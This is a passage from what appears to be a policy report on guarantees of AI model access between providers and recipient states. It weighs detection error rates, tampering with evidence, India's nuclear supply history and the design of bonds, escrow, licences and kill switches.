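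The 2 per cent figure is invented, and nobody knows the true one. If 20 per cent of recipients misused their access, about 82 per cent of those flagged once would be guilty. A provider that already distrusts a recipient and an ally that trusts the recipient could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same flag, even if they agreed on how well the detector works.

A reader commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* argues that a cheating recipient could also exploit false alarms by making its activity look like the usual errors until inspectors learned to ignore them.

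### Faked signals and suppressed signals

These error rates hold only if nobody tampers with the evidence. A rival could fake a signal of misuse, which worries Patell and Guest in the case of automatic penalties. A provider could also fake one by adding false entries to its own logs. A guilty recipient would want to suppress a true signal by deleting records or disconnecting a sensor.

Protecting against one kind of tampering can make another kind easier. Suppose three independent sensors monitor a recipient and a saboteur has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each.

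| Sensors that must agree before a penalty | Chance of faking misuse | Chance of suppressing real misuse |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 27% | 0.1% |

An agreement could require evidence from one sensor for an inquiry, from two for a short suspension and from all three for termination. Different parties would have to control the sensors, because a provider that ran all three could fake their readings together.

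A provider's logs would also be stronger evidence if the provider gave the neutral body a digital fingerprint of them every hour, because any later change to those logs would produce a mismatch. The fingerprint would not expose an entry that was false from the start, such as one that attributes a forbidden request to the recipient when a thief used the recipient's password.

The Trench's *Evidence poisoning*, which discusses disinformation and international investigations, notes that people may plant information years in advance to make a later accusation plausible. It adds that states may dispute a finding for political reasons even when investigators have followed agreed procedures and used the best available science.

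Automating the penalty does not avoid this problem. *Smart treaties* (2025) considers treaties written as computer programs that enforce themselves. The parties cannot be trusted to report violations, so the program needs a source of information that they all trust. If that source is a person or an institution, the penalty still depends on somebody's judgement.

### How fast harm happens and how long an inquiry takes

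Cyber misuse can be over before almost any inquiry is finished. In the 2025 espionage case, the attackers needed only hours for important steps. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, METR's investigators had access to OpenAI's premises but did not publish their report until 26 August. A government accused of spying would probably cooperate less. Even the snapback of UN sanctions takes 30 days, and trade disputes can take years, so only a suspension based on early suspicion is likely to interrupt a cyberattack.

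A state might get the advice it needed for a weapon from an AI in an afternoon, then spend months or years making and testing the weapon, although it is uncertain how much AI could shorten that work. An inquiry could therefore finish before anyone used the weapon. Cutting off the state's AI access at that point would not take back the advice, so other governments would need to respond in other ways, such as by blocking shipments of materials.

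Covert training leaves more time if inspectors check often. Suppose a forbidden run takes 90 days and inspectors need 30 days to resolve a suspicion. If they count chip-hours every 30 days, a run that starts just after one count could first raise suspicion on day 30, and they would have an answer by day 60. If they count every 90 days, the answer would come on day 120, a month after the model is finished. Daley writes that detection after a state has trained and copied a model provides "information, not a warning", and recommends checks during training and a fast procedure for challenges.

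### Trials before an agreement

Nobody yet knows the error rates of such a system, but governments and companies could measure them before signing an agreement. One team could use ordinary accounts to attack test networks while others did legitimate security work on the same service. Investigators who did not know which accounts belonged to the attackers would try to find them and identify who had sent them. The organisers would record successes, false accusations and how long each answer took. In some rounds, another team should try to frame an innocent user.

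To test whether covert training can be detected, an operator could try to hide a small run among declared jobs. Privacy-preserving checks need a different test, in which analysts see only the approved outputs and try to work out the secrets behind them. Daley suggests agreeing in advance on what the attackers in these tests can do, disclosing who pays for the tests, and having others repeat them, so that opponents of an agreement find it harder to invent technical objections later.

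If a detector produces no false alarms in *n* innocent cases, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent would take 60 cases without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.2 per cent would take 1,500. With 150 real recipients, reaching 1,500 would take ten years. Simulated cases would be much quicker, but real recipients may behave in ways the organisers did not think of.

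The history of nuclear monitoring suggests starting early. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring methods for the nuclear test ban treaty, and thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete system first, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly when governments want to. An access guarantee could likewise start with a few recipients and low-risk models while its members learn how often the alarms are false.

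## What India's nuclear supply shows about irrevocable supply and cutoffs

India's nuclear history includes both of the failures that an AI access guarantee is meant to prevent. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and could not take back. In 1982 the United States stopped fuelling an Indian power station, although India had kept to the agreement that covered it. In 2007 Indian and American negotiators agreed a text meant to protect each country from the other.

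### A reactor that Canada could not take back

In April 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as part of an aid programme. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement, records that India was to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes and that either country could supply the fuel. The United States sold India heavy water on a similar promise. Heavy water slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. This kind of reactor also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb.

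Canada had little power to check how India used the plutonium. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records that a Canadian diplomat showed an American official the terms in confidence. India would inspect itself. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although the terms stated that nobody could tell it apart from plutonium from Indian fuel in the same reactor. The American replied that, in his view, Canada had no safeguards.

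The diplomat explained that Canada was too deeply involved by then to insist on better terms. If it had refused, India might have finished the reactor alone, and a failure would have damaged Canada's prestige. In the usual hold-up argument, the recipient is trapped by its investment, but here the provider was.

Before the test, both suppliers told India how they understood its promises. In 1970 the United States wrote that it would not regard using CIRUS plutonium in "peaceful nuclear explosives" as a peaceful use. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning after Indian statistics on plutonium production stopped appearing, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). India maintained that peaceful purposes could include explosions. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable from the American embassy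 in Delhi on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) noted this disagreement and found no sign that Indian officials had lied about their policy.

India's government insisted that it had broken no agreement with Canada, as The Statesman recounts. That defence depends on a broad reading of "peaceful", and it weakened when India later admitted testing a weapon design, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006). The American complaint was also harder to establish because CIRUS contained heavy water from India and a third country as well as from the United States. The US government looked into whether India had broken the heavy-water contract and decided that a "conclusive answer was not possible", as the Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy* reports.

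The United States also had a reason not to press the matter, because it was still seeking assurances from India about Tarapur, the power station it supplied with fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) argued that the government had to raise the heavy water with India, but only after the exchanges on Tarapur finished. A provider with several supply agreements may likewise overlook misuse under one of them to protect another.

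Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once. It formally ended cooperation in May 1976 after talks on stricter safeguards failed, according to a background note by David Martin. Canada could withhold fuel, equipment and expert help, but India kept the CIRUS reactor, the plutonium and what its engineers had learned. CIRUS was India's main source of weapons plutonium until a larger reactor began operating in the 1980s, according to Arms Control Wonk (2005), and it ran until 2010. India also kept its Canadian-type power reactors running and built more from the design, according to the Electricity Forum's *Canada ends 3--year ban on atomic co-operation with India*. The Soviet Union replaced some of what Canada had withheld.

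### Fuel that the United States stopped supplying

Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply all the enriched uranium that two American-supplied reactors at Tarapur would need for about 30 years. In return, India agreed to use only American fuel there, to keep it under international inspection, and not to extract plutonium from the used fuel without American consent. Warren Christopher, then deputy secretary of state, told a U.S. Senate (1980) hearing that India had met all its obligations under the agreement.

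The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 added a condition that India had not accepted. After a grace period of about two years, a country that US law did not count as a nuclear-weapon state could receive American fuel only if it opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors, even those it had built itself. India said it would do so only when every other state did, including the nuclear powers.

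The United States delivered the fuel in roughly yearly shipments, and each needed an export licence. Tarapur's supply therefore worked much like an AI licence that expires unless renewed, and slow paperwork alone could disrupt it. Delays forced the station to run below full power, and by August 1979 it had almost no fresh fuel left.

India had two applications pending, for about 38 tons in total. The American nuclear regulator rejected both because the shipments would occur after 10 March 1980, when it believed the grace period ended. State Department lawyers replied that India had applied in time and that only the US government's delays had pushed the decision past that date. Under the regulator's interpretation, a provider could cut off supply by processing applications slowly.

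President Carter overruled the regulator in June 1980. Congress could still have blocked the shipments, and ThePrint recounts that Carter telephoned half a dozen senators to prevent this. Congress did not block them, but the administration told Congress that later shipments would have to meet the new condition.

Christopher argued for supplying the fuel largely because of what India might do without it. India considered itself bound by the 1963 agreement only as long as the United States kept supplying fuel. If deliveries stopped, India might remove Tarapur from inspection or extract plutonium from the used American fuel. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, said that fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium and called it "a kind of hostage". Rowen thought the United States was close to giving in to blackmail, and pointed out that India expected its obligations to end in 1993 anyway,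 when the agreement expired.

Senators John Glenn and Abraham Ribicoff opposed the shipments. Glenn said that if the United States made an exception for India, it would find it extremely difficult to refuse other countries. Ribicoff added that earlier concessions, including a previous shipment and the lack of protest over the heavy water, had won nothing from India.

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over the supply, as India's foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of parliament. French fuel arrived in May 1983. *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*, a historian's account, describes France as the "non-US, non-Soviet option", which would keep India supplied without giving Moscow more influence. By helping to find its own replacement, the United States made the cutoff less disruptive for India and much less effective as a penalty.

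In India's view, the United States had punished a civilian plant, already open to inspectors, for activities elsewhere. The government told the Parliament of India (1981) that it could not accept "new and extraneous considerations" in a supply the two countries had already settled. The United States replied that India had given its suppliers good reason to ask for wider inspections by exploding one device and not ruling out more. Glenn called the 1974 test a prime motivation for the Act.

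India has the stronger case, and the cutoff looks wrongful. Christopher's testimony rules out a breach at Tarapur, so the American case has to rely on CIRUS. But other agreements covered CIRUS, and the United States could not prove that India had misused the heavy water there. Still, the Act was more than a pretext, because it applied the same rule to other states without nuclear weapons. A legislature can cause a wrongful cutoff by changing the rules for everyone in response to one state's conduct.

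The cutoff also failed to get India to accept the wider inspections. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2005), officials said they wanted to exempt India from the requirement to open every facility to inspection, in exchange for inspection of its civilian plants alone.

### The terms agreed in 2007

The United States and India announced the agreed text of their nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2007. President Bush sent it to Congress in September 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, and the two countries signed it that October. The clauses summarised below are from the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007).

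| Subject | What the text provides | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | No use of supplied items in any nuclear explosive device | The United States |
| Export licences | An explanation on request if processing will take over two months; urgent talks after a refusal or a four-month delay | India |
| Fuel | American support for a reserve to cover disruptions over the reactors' lifetime, and for finding other suppliers | India |
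| Inspection | Permanent inspection of India's civilian facilities | The United States |
| "Corrective measures" | India may act to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel supplies fail | India |
| Termination | A year's notice with reasons; cooperation can stop sooner if the party seeking termination decides that talks cannot succeed | The United States, as the main supplier |
| Return of supplied items | Either side may demand them back, after consultations and with compensation | The United States, though it must pay |
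| Disputes | The parties negotiate | Whichever side can act alone |

The negotiators seem to have learned from both earlier disputes. The ban on explosive devices settles the argument over what "peaceful" meant that followed the 1974 test, and the licensing deadlines address the kind of delay that left Tarapur short of fuel. The agreement also states that it will not affect either country's uninspected nuclear activities. The United States therefore could not use it to object to India's military programme, though it had objected to India's uninspected facilities after 1978.

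A government that wants to end the agreement must first consult the other. Both sides agree to consider whether the trouble arose from "a changed security environment" or from similar actions by other states, which would help India if it tested a weapon after a rival did. If the complaint is about a breach, they consider whether it was accidental and how serious it was. If the complaint concerns an inspection agreement, a finding of non-compliance by the IAEA's Board, a neutral body, is "a crucial factor" but does not decide the outcome.

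These steps can slow a cutoff but not prevent it. The party seeking termination decides whether consultations have failed, and no arbitrator can overrule it. The Indian critic Chellaney concluded in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released* (2007) that the United States could end cooperation at will and did not have to arrange other suppliers first.

The right to demand items back costs more to use. The government demanding their return must first discuss how to keep the other country's reactors running, then pay fair market value for the items and the costs of removal. It owes this payment even if the other country is at fault. The payment might not cover the electricity that the reactors can no longer produce.

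The Indian journalist Varadarajan (2007) read the text more favourably than Chellaney. The article on termination and return is expressly not meant to weaken the parties' rights under the article on fuel, so India would keep its assurances and its right to corrective measures. But most of the fuel assurances commit the United States to support a reserve, join negotiations or call a meeting of suppliers, so India could keep all those rights and still have no claim to a particular shipment.

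The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India* argued that the assurances would end with the agreement. The agreement's text only partly supports this. The promises to build a reserve and bring in other suppliers are not among the provisions that survive termination, but the paragraph containing India's corrective measures and its promise of permanent inspection is.

### What would follow another Indian test

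The agreement does not mention nuclear tests, so each government could describe it differently to its own legislature. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told India's parliament in August 2007 that the agreement did not affect India's right to test. That month the American negotiator, Nicholas Burns, agreed that India could test, but said the president would then have "the right to end the agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Advances*. US law requires the United States to end nuclear trade with India if India tests, though the president can waive this requirement and Congress can overturn the waiver.

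These two statements are compatible, but the governments disagreed about how hard a cutoff would hit India. The Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008) sets American answers to Congress beside Indian statements:

- India's foreign minister said the reserve and other assurances would keep the reactors running if cooperation stopped. American officials said the assurances covered only disruptions that were not India's fault, and were not meant to "insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test".
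- The head of India's atomic energy commission said cooperation "cannot be stopped abruptly". American officials said the United States could give notice and stop cooperating at the same moment, and could then demand its supplies back.
- Singh spoke of a reserve for the reactors' whole lifetime. US law called for one that met "reasonable reactor operating requirements", and the two governments had not discussed what that meant.

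The size of the reserve matters as much as the wording. Tarapur's two pending shipments in 1980 averaged 19 tons a year. At that rate, a one-year reserve would have given India some time to find another supplier. A reserve of about 210 tons would have covered the 11 years from 1982 to the end of the 1963 agreement, making an American cutoff almost harmless and removing most of the penalty for another nuclear test.

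Nobody defined "corrective measures" either. The Carnegie Endowment thought the term probably meant running the reactors on India's own fuel without inspections. That reading conflicts with India's promise in the same paragraph to allow inspection "in perpetuity", so each government could cite the provision that suited it.

The vague wording probably made the agreement possible, since neither parliament would easily have accepted the other government's reading. The vagueness would cause problems only after another Indian nuclear test, when the two governments would have to settle the meaning during a crisis. In 2005 India repeated its pledge not to test, and the question of which reading would prevail has not yet come up.

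### What carries over to AI

For AI, the most relevant question from this history is whether a recipient's promises still bind it after a cutoff. India held that it had made its 1963 promises in exchange for fuel, so the United States risked losing its control over the used fuel if it stopped deliveries. A state that had agreed not to train frontier models would probably reason the same way. If its promise ended with its access, the provider would have created a competitor, but if the promise continued, the state would have neither foreign AI nor the right to build its own. The 2007 text is meant to preserve both the recipient's obligations and its freedom to protect itself, and it leaves the conflict between them to negotiation.

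Compensation can also be applied to AI access. If a provider must pay *W*, the harm of a wrongful cutoff, every time it cuts off a recipient, guilty or not, it will wait until *pM*, the expected harm from misuse, exceeds *W*. When *M* is nine times *W*, the probability of misuse must exceed about 11 per cent, close to the earlier threshold of 10 per cent. However, the payment would have to cover the recipient's real losses, and a failed benefits system could cost much more than the market value of some returned chips.

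Weights differ from fuel because using them does not consume them. A hosted model is more like the fuel for Tarapur, since the provider must keep supplying it. Plain weights are more like the CIRUS reactor, but they put the recipient in an even stronger position, because CIRUS still needed fuel and India could not quickly copy it. A right of return would be useless for weights, since the recipient could keep a copy, but it could work for chips, which a provider could in principle demand back and pay for.

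Reactors are also easier to see than computing tasks. An American satellite photographed the CIRUS site in 1966. The 1974 test still surprised the United States, partly because its intelligence agencies had given India's programme a low priority. The agencies knew where India could make plutonium but not what it planned to do, and they would learn even less about how a data centre was being used from a satellite image.

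Even when investigators find misuse, they may struggle to trace it to what the provider supplied. The 2007 text applies American rights to mixed nuclear materials in proportion to the American share. If 30 of every 100 tons of uranium used in an Indian-built reactor are American, those rights cover 30 per cent of the resulting plutonium. No comparable accounting exists for a model that a recipient has trained partly on a supplied model's answers and partly on its own data. The provider and recipient would have to decide in advance whether any use of those answers counts, because they could not measure the share afterwards.

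AI models also go out of date much faster than reactors. CIRUS ran for 50 years, and the 2007 agreement has an initial term of 40. The same kind of fuel can run a reactor for its whole life, but a reserve copy of today's best AI model might be no better than a free one within months, judging by how closely open models followed closed ones in 2026. The copy could still keep existing services running, though the computing power to run it may be scarcer and so matter more as a reserve. A year's notice would also be far too long for a provider that suspected a cyberattack, and even the four-month limit on licensing delays could outlast a model's lead over its rivals.

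India was also an unusual recipient. It had its own scientists and uranium, a friendly superpower, and enough strategic importance for an American president to lobby senators on its behalf. The threat of a cutoff may work better against states with fewer alternatives. After the 1974 test, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology from states that had not ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified it within about two years. They may have had other reasons, and these cases can't show how often such bargains hold.

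## Whether one design can satisfy both providers and recipients

A provider will sign an access guarantee if it expects to do better by signing than by refusing, and a recipient will sign if it expects to do better than it would alone. Both can sign even if they disagree about almost everything else, including how likely misuse is.

### Two conditions for a deal

For one design to satisfy both sides, the provider's gain has to exceed the harm it expects from misuse before a cutoff takes effect, and the recipient's gain over going alone has to exceed the loss it expects from a wrongful cutoff. Both conditions depend on the delay before a cutoff takes effect, because a longer delay gives an innocent recipient more notice but also gives a guilty one more time to misuse the access.

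Suppose the provider would gain 10 units from the guarantee. It sees a 5 per cent chance that the recipient will misuse the AI, and misuse would do 2 units of harm a day. Each day of delay then reduces the provider's expected gain by 0.1 units (0.05 × 2), so it will accept a delay of up to 100 days.

The recipient would gain 15, but it sees a 30 per cent chance of a wrongful cutoff. If it were cut off without warning, it would lose 100. Each day of notice would reduce that loss by 1 because the recipient could move some services elsewhere. With 50 days' notice, its expected loss is 15 (0.3 × 50), which equals its gain, so it needs at least 50 days. Any delay from 50 to 100 days therefore suits both sides.

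More generally, let *A* be the provider's gain, *B* the recipient's gain, *p* the chance of misuse, *h* the harm it does each day, *r* the risk of a wrongful cutoff, and *W* the recipient's loss if it gets no notice. A delay of *D* days satisfies both sides when

*W* − *B*/*r* ≤ *D* ≤ *A*/(*ph*).

Now suppose a more capable model could do 10 units of harm a day. The provider will tolerate a delay of only 20 days, but the recipient still needs 50, so no delay suits both.

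Payments between the two cannot close this gap. The provider would lose 0.5 for each day of delay, while the recipient would save only 0.3, so their combined losses are smallest with no delay. Without a delay, the recipient would expect to lose 30 in order to gain 15. The provider would have to pay it 15 to sign, which is more than the provider's whole gain.

A neutral body could make one design acceptable to both sides by making wrongful cutoffs rarer. If it reduced the risk from 30 to 10 per cent, the recipient's expected loss would be only 10 even without notice, and the recipient would sign. The provider would sign too if rulings took less than 20 days. If the recipient could use a 20-day hearing to prepare, its loss from a wrongful cutoff would be 80. It could then accept a risk of up to about 19 per cent, so the body could be somewhat less reliable.

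### What the example leaves out

The provider's delay starts when misuse begins, but the notice period starts only when someone tells the recipient that access may end. If the provider takes 30 days to detect misuse, it can offer at most 70 days' notice in the milder case. In the more dangerous case, the 20 days would be over before anyone complained, so no ruling would be fast enough.

Misuse may also do most of its harm at once. If a single act would cause harm of 300, the expected harm would be 15, so the provider would refuse no matter how quickly it could cut off access afterwards.

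The chance of misuse also depends on the delay. A longer delay lets a recipient gain more before it loses access, which makes misuse more tempting. If a long delay raised the chance from 5 to 10 per cent, the provider's limit in the milder case would fall from 100 days to 50.

A deal that suits both sides at first may stop doing so as the recipient grows more dependent and has more to lose. If its loss from a cutoff without notice grew from 100 to 160, it would need 110 days' notice, but the provider would still offer no more than 100 days. By then the recipient might have no good alternative, so it would probably stay with less protection than it wanted.

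A recipient may also sign because its alternative is terrible. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to anyone else. A state deciding whether to join would compare membership with having few or no chips, and might accept a high risk of wrongful cutoff, so its signature would not show that the treaty protected it well. The two conditions also leave out harm to people in other countries, unless the provider cares about it.

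### The five positions compared

| Position | Time to stop misuse after detection | Protection from wrongful cutoff | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable access | Never, though the model gradually falls behind | Complete for the model already supplied; none for later models or replacement chips | A recipient whose government or aims change |
| Retained cutoff | Hours, for a hosted model | Only the provider's promise and self-interest | A provider's government that acts in haste or wants a concession |
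| Graduated sanctions | Hours for grave acts; several rounds of penalties for lesser ones | Mistakes cost less, but the provider may still judge its own case | A single catastrophic act, or a provider that calls a small offence grave |
| Disablement after a neutral ruling | Days at best, years at worst | Strong, if the provider cannot act alone | Deadlock, capture, or a provider that ignores the ruling |
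| Time-limited licences | Whenever the remaining licences run out | As much notice as the reserve of licences allows | Whoever signs the renewals, or a recipient that breaks the lock |

An agreement can use graduated sanctions, neutral rulings and licences together because they settle different questions. The sanctions set the size of a penalty, a neutral ruling determines whether anyone may impose it, and a licence determines what happens if nobody acts.

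The neutral body may be the hardest part to build. Petrie and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find or create an institution that all the major powers would trust with authority over AI. They propose using tamper-resistant chips as the trusted third party instead. A chip could enforce a limit on the size of a training run without favouring either side, provided both trusted its makers. But it could not determine the purpose of a request, so people would still have to judge many accusations of misuse.

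### Permanent copies of less dangerous models

Irrevocable access can satisfy the provider if the model is harmless enough. Suppose nobody can withdraw a model that stays useful for 500 days. The provider in the example could then accept misuse that did up to 0.4 units of harm a day, since 0.05 × 0.4 × 500 = 10.

An agreement could therefore combine a permanent copy of an older model with revocable access to a newer one. Suppose the older model could do 0.2 units of harm a day and the newer one 10. Over 500 days, the expected harm from the permanent copy is 5 units. That leaves 5 units of the provider's gain to offset the expected harm from the newer model, which is enough for a delay of 10 days before revocation.

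If the permanent copy keeps basic services running, the recipient might lose 50 instead of 100 from a wrongful cutoff without notice. With a 30 per cent risk of such a cutoff, its expected loss would be 15, so it would need no notice. The two sides could then agree on any delay of up to 10 days for the more dangerous model without a neutral body, although each would still have to trust its own estimate of the risks.

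The copy would protect the recipient less as the recipient's services came to depend on newer models. The agreement could therefore require the provider to hand over each model once someone else had published one about as capable. The handover would add little danger, because the recipient could already download the rival model. It would still help the recipient, whose services could keep running on a model they already worked with. Based on how far open models trailed closed ones in 2026, the wait might have been three to seven months.

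Companies would probably object to handing over weights that could reveal how they built their models, though encrypting the weights might reduce that concern. The rule would also stop working if governments banned the publication of powerful models, since no published rival would then trigger the handover.

### Suspending first and ruling afterwards

A provider that must wait for a ruling before suspending access has to fit both detection and the hearing into the time it can tolerate. If it can suspend access on suspicion, it can use all of that time for detection, which would be 20 days for the more dangerous model in the example.

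The recipient would then face two risks. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance of a wrongful suspension, which would lose it 10, and a 10 per cent chance of a mistaken final ruling, which would lose it 100. Its expected loss is 13 (3 + 10), so it would still sign for a gain of 15. But if it expected 0.5 wrongful suspensions instead of 0.3, its expected loss would equal its gain. A limit on repeated suspensions could therefore determine whether the recipient signs.

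Scher and colleagues drafted such a procedure, which gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. They chose short deadlines, hoping members would wait for a ruling before acting alone. But the draft sets no deadline for the ruling itself, and the United States and China, as the Executive Council's first members, would have to agree on it.

The same draft lets any member act first in an emergency, by sabotage or military force, against a project that is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States and China could each apparently block a finding against themselves. An access guarantee that let the provider suspend access before a ruling would need a reviewer that the provider could not veto. Otherwise, the suspension would in practice last as long as the provider wished.

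### Renewing licences by default

Renewal by default works best when misuse does harm slowly. In the milder case, the provider could tolerate 100 days of misuse. Suppose it takes 10 days to detect misuse, the neutral body takes 30 days to rule, and the recipient holds one 30-day licence in reserve. Licences keep renewing until the ruling, after which the recipient has between 30 and 60 days of access left. Misuse would last at most 100 days, and an innocent recipient would have at least 60 days after the complaint to prepare. Both sides would sign even if the risk of a wrongful cutoff stayed at 30 per cent.

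For the more dangerous model, the whole process would have to fit into 20 days. Detection might take five days and the ruling eight, with weekly licences and no reserve. The recipient might have only eight days' notice, so it would sign only if the body also kept the risk of a wrongful cutoff below about 16 per cent.

These calculations assume that the provider obeys the default. If it alone can sign renewals, the agreement has to make a wrongful refusal expensive.

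### Bonds and hostages

A provider could keep the power to cut access but pledge something valuable that it would lose if it used that power wrongly. Economists call such a pledge a hostage. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes credible threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage, from credible commitments, in which both sides act to protect their relationship. Under an access guarantee, each side could make a pledge, which the provider would lose if it cut access wrongfully and the recipient would lose if it misused its access.

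Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, sets out when this works. In the simplest version, one person decides whether to trust another who would gain by breaking that trust. Beforehand, the second person can hand over a hostage and will lose it only by breaking trust. Let *T* be what that person gets by breaking trust, *R* what they get by keeping it, and *K* what the hostage is worth to them. Trust is safe if

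*K* > *T* − *R*.

If a wrongful cutoff would win the provider concessions worth 40, a bond worth more than 40 to the provider would remove the temptation, even if the bond were worth nothing to the recipient. Raub repeats an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper wants to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can make their silence believable by confessing to some act that would expose them to blackmail, though the confession may have no other value to the kidnapper.

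A bond can also compensate the victim. Raub compares two employees whose employer has paid to train them. One buys a house near work, which makes leaving costly, but the employer would get nothing if they left. The other agrees to repay some of the training costs if they leave early, which discourages them from leaving and reduces the employer's loss if they do.

Suppose the provider must pay the recipient 50 after a wrongful cutoff. The recipient's loss without notice falls from 100 to 50, which is as useful to it as 50 days' notice. But compensation alone only moves the other 50 to the provider. If the provider behaves as before, with a 30 per cent chance of a wrongful cutoff, it expects to pay 15, which is more than it gains from the guarantee, so it refuses to sign.

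The bond helps if it also makes the provider more careful. If the bond reduced the risk to 10 per cent, the provider would expect to pay 5 and would have 5 left to cover misuse. The provider could then tolerate 10 days of delay, even with the more dangerous model.

Somebody still has to decide whether a cutoff was wrongful, because a provider that had to pay after every cutoff would hesitate to make justified ones. The 2007 US-India agreement imposes that kind of payment on a country that demands its supplies back. But the ruling no longer has to be fast, since the provider could cut access within hours and the neutral body could take months to decide who owed what. A recipient whose hospitals lost access would still suffer in the meantime, so this arrangement suits services whose loss money can compensate for.

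In Raub's simplest model, an honest party would pledge almost anything because it expects never to lose the pledge. But providers and judges make mistakes, so even an honest provider could lose its pledge and will limit what it offers. A bond large enough to deter deliberate cutoffs might therefore be larger than an honest provider would accept.

The holder must also be willing to carry out the threat. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* discusses John Marshal, an English nobleman who gave King Stephen his son as a hostage and then broke his word. The king had overestimated how much Marshal cared about his son's safety, and he would not kill the boy. A recipient that depended on the provider for its defence might likewise hesitate to seize the provider's assets, and the provider could guess this.

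The opposite problem arises if the holder wants the hostage for itself. A recipient that hosted valuable chips might falsely claim a wrongful cutoff to keep them. The provider could reduce this temptation with a lock that let the recipient disable the chips but not use them, though the recipient would then receive no compensation for a real one.

### Assets held by a third party

In an escrow, an independent third party holds the bond, so neither side has to hold the other's. The third party returns the assets only if their owner keeps its promise. Patell and Guest consider using escrow to back up the US promise not to threaten other states' survival.

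They prefer escrow to gestures that cost the same whether or not the state keeps its word. A state planning to break its promise would be just as willing to pay for one of these gestures, because it would expect to profit later. For the same reason, a provider that spent heavily on signing ceremonies and training courses would prove little about its future conduct.

Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with escrow: when to return the assets, how much to deposit, and how to stop the owner from taking them back by force.

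If the third party returns the assets on a fixed date, the owner can wait and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest's best answer is to deposit something the owner can keep using, such as chips hosted abroad, which could stay in escrow indefinitely. An access guarantee could use the same solution, but the recipient would do better to host chips that served the provider's other customers. If the chips ran the models the recipient itself relied on, seizing or destroying them would cut off its own service too.

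The size of the deposit is a serious problem for the promise Patell and Guest have in mind. A state might gain so much by dominating its rivals that no politically feasible deposit would deter it. The power shift problem applies to the deposit too, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts.

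This difficulty is smaller for AI access. A provider that cuts off one recipient might gain a trade concession, which is worth far less than lasting dominance over its rivals. A deposit of chips or money could plausibly be worth more than that concession, at least while the recipient is small and the provider is not yet overwhelmingly powerful.

A provider with very strong armed forces could still take its assets back from the third party. As a partial remedy, Patell and Guest propose that the third party destroy the assets as soon as it detects a broken promise, so that an aggressor would have to attack both the third party and its original target at once. For a small recipient, the more likely danger is that the third party gives in to diplomatic pressure, so the recipient would want one that does not depend on the provider.

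### Shared and mutual kill switches

States could also share the power to shut AI systems down. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that democracies build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that could do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

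Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, a mathematical method that would let any six of the nine parts unlock the weights but would reveal nothing to anyone with only five.

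MacAskill intends both measures to stop the United States from taking full control after the project has built AGI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the proposal, concedes that the United States might not accept them. It offers a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. MacAskill also writes there that he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

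Countries outside the project could be "in good standing" if they did not attack its members or train very large models without permission. They could then buy restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. This arrangement closely resembles an access guarantee, but these countries would not hold a kill switch or any part of the weights.

They could also lose their good standing by a two-thirds vote. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and the other founders 15 per cent between them, so the founders could just reach two-thirds if they all agreed. Major decisions would also need the support of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could protect an outsider, but an outsider that few founders supported would have no protection of its own.

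The kill switches might make access less secure for these countries. If each of the nine founders could use a switch alone, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be about 17 per cent (1 − 0.98^9). A quarrel between the United States and another founder could then interrupt services in countries that had no part in it.

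Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches in their commentary on withdrawal, but leave them out of the treaty text. The United States and China could install switches inside each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters. The commentary's other options are chip licences that several countries must renew and AI infrastructure held in third countries.

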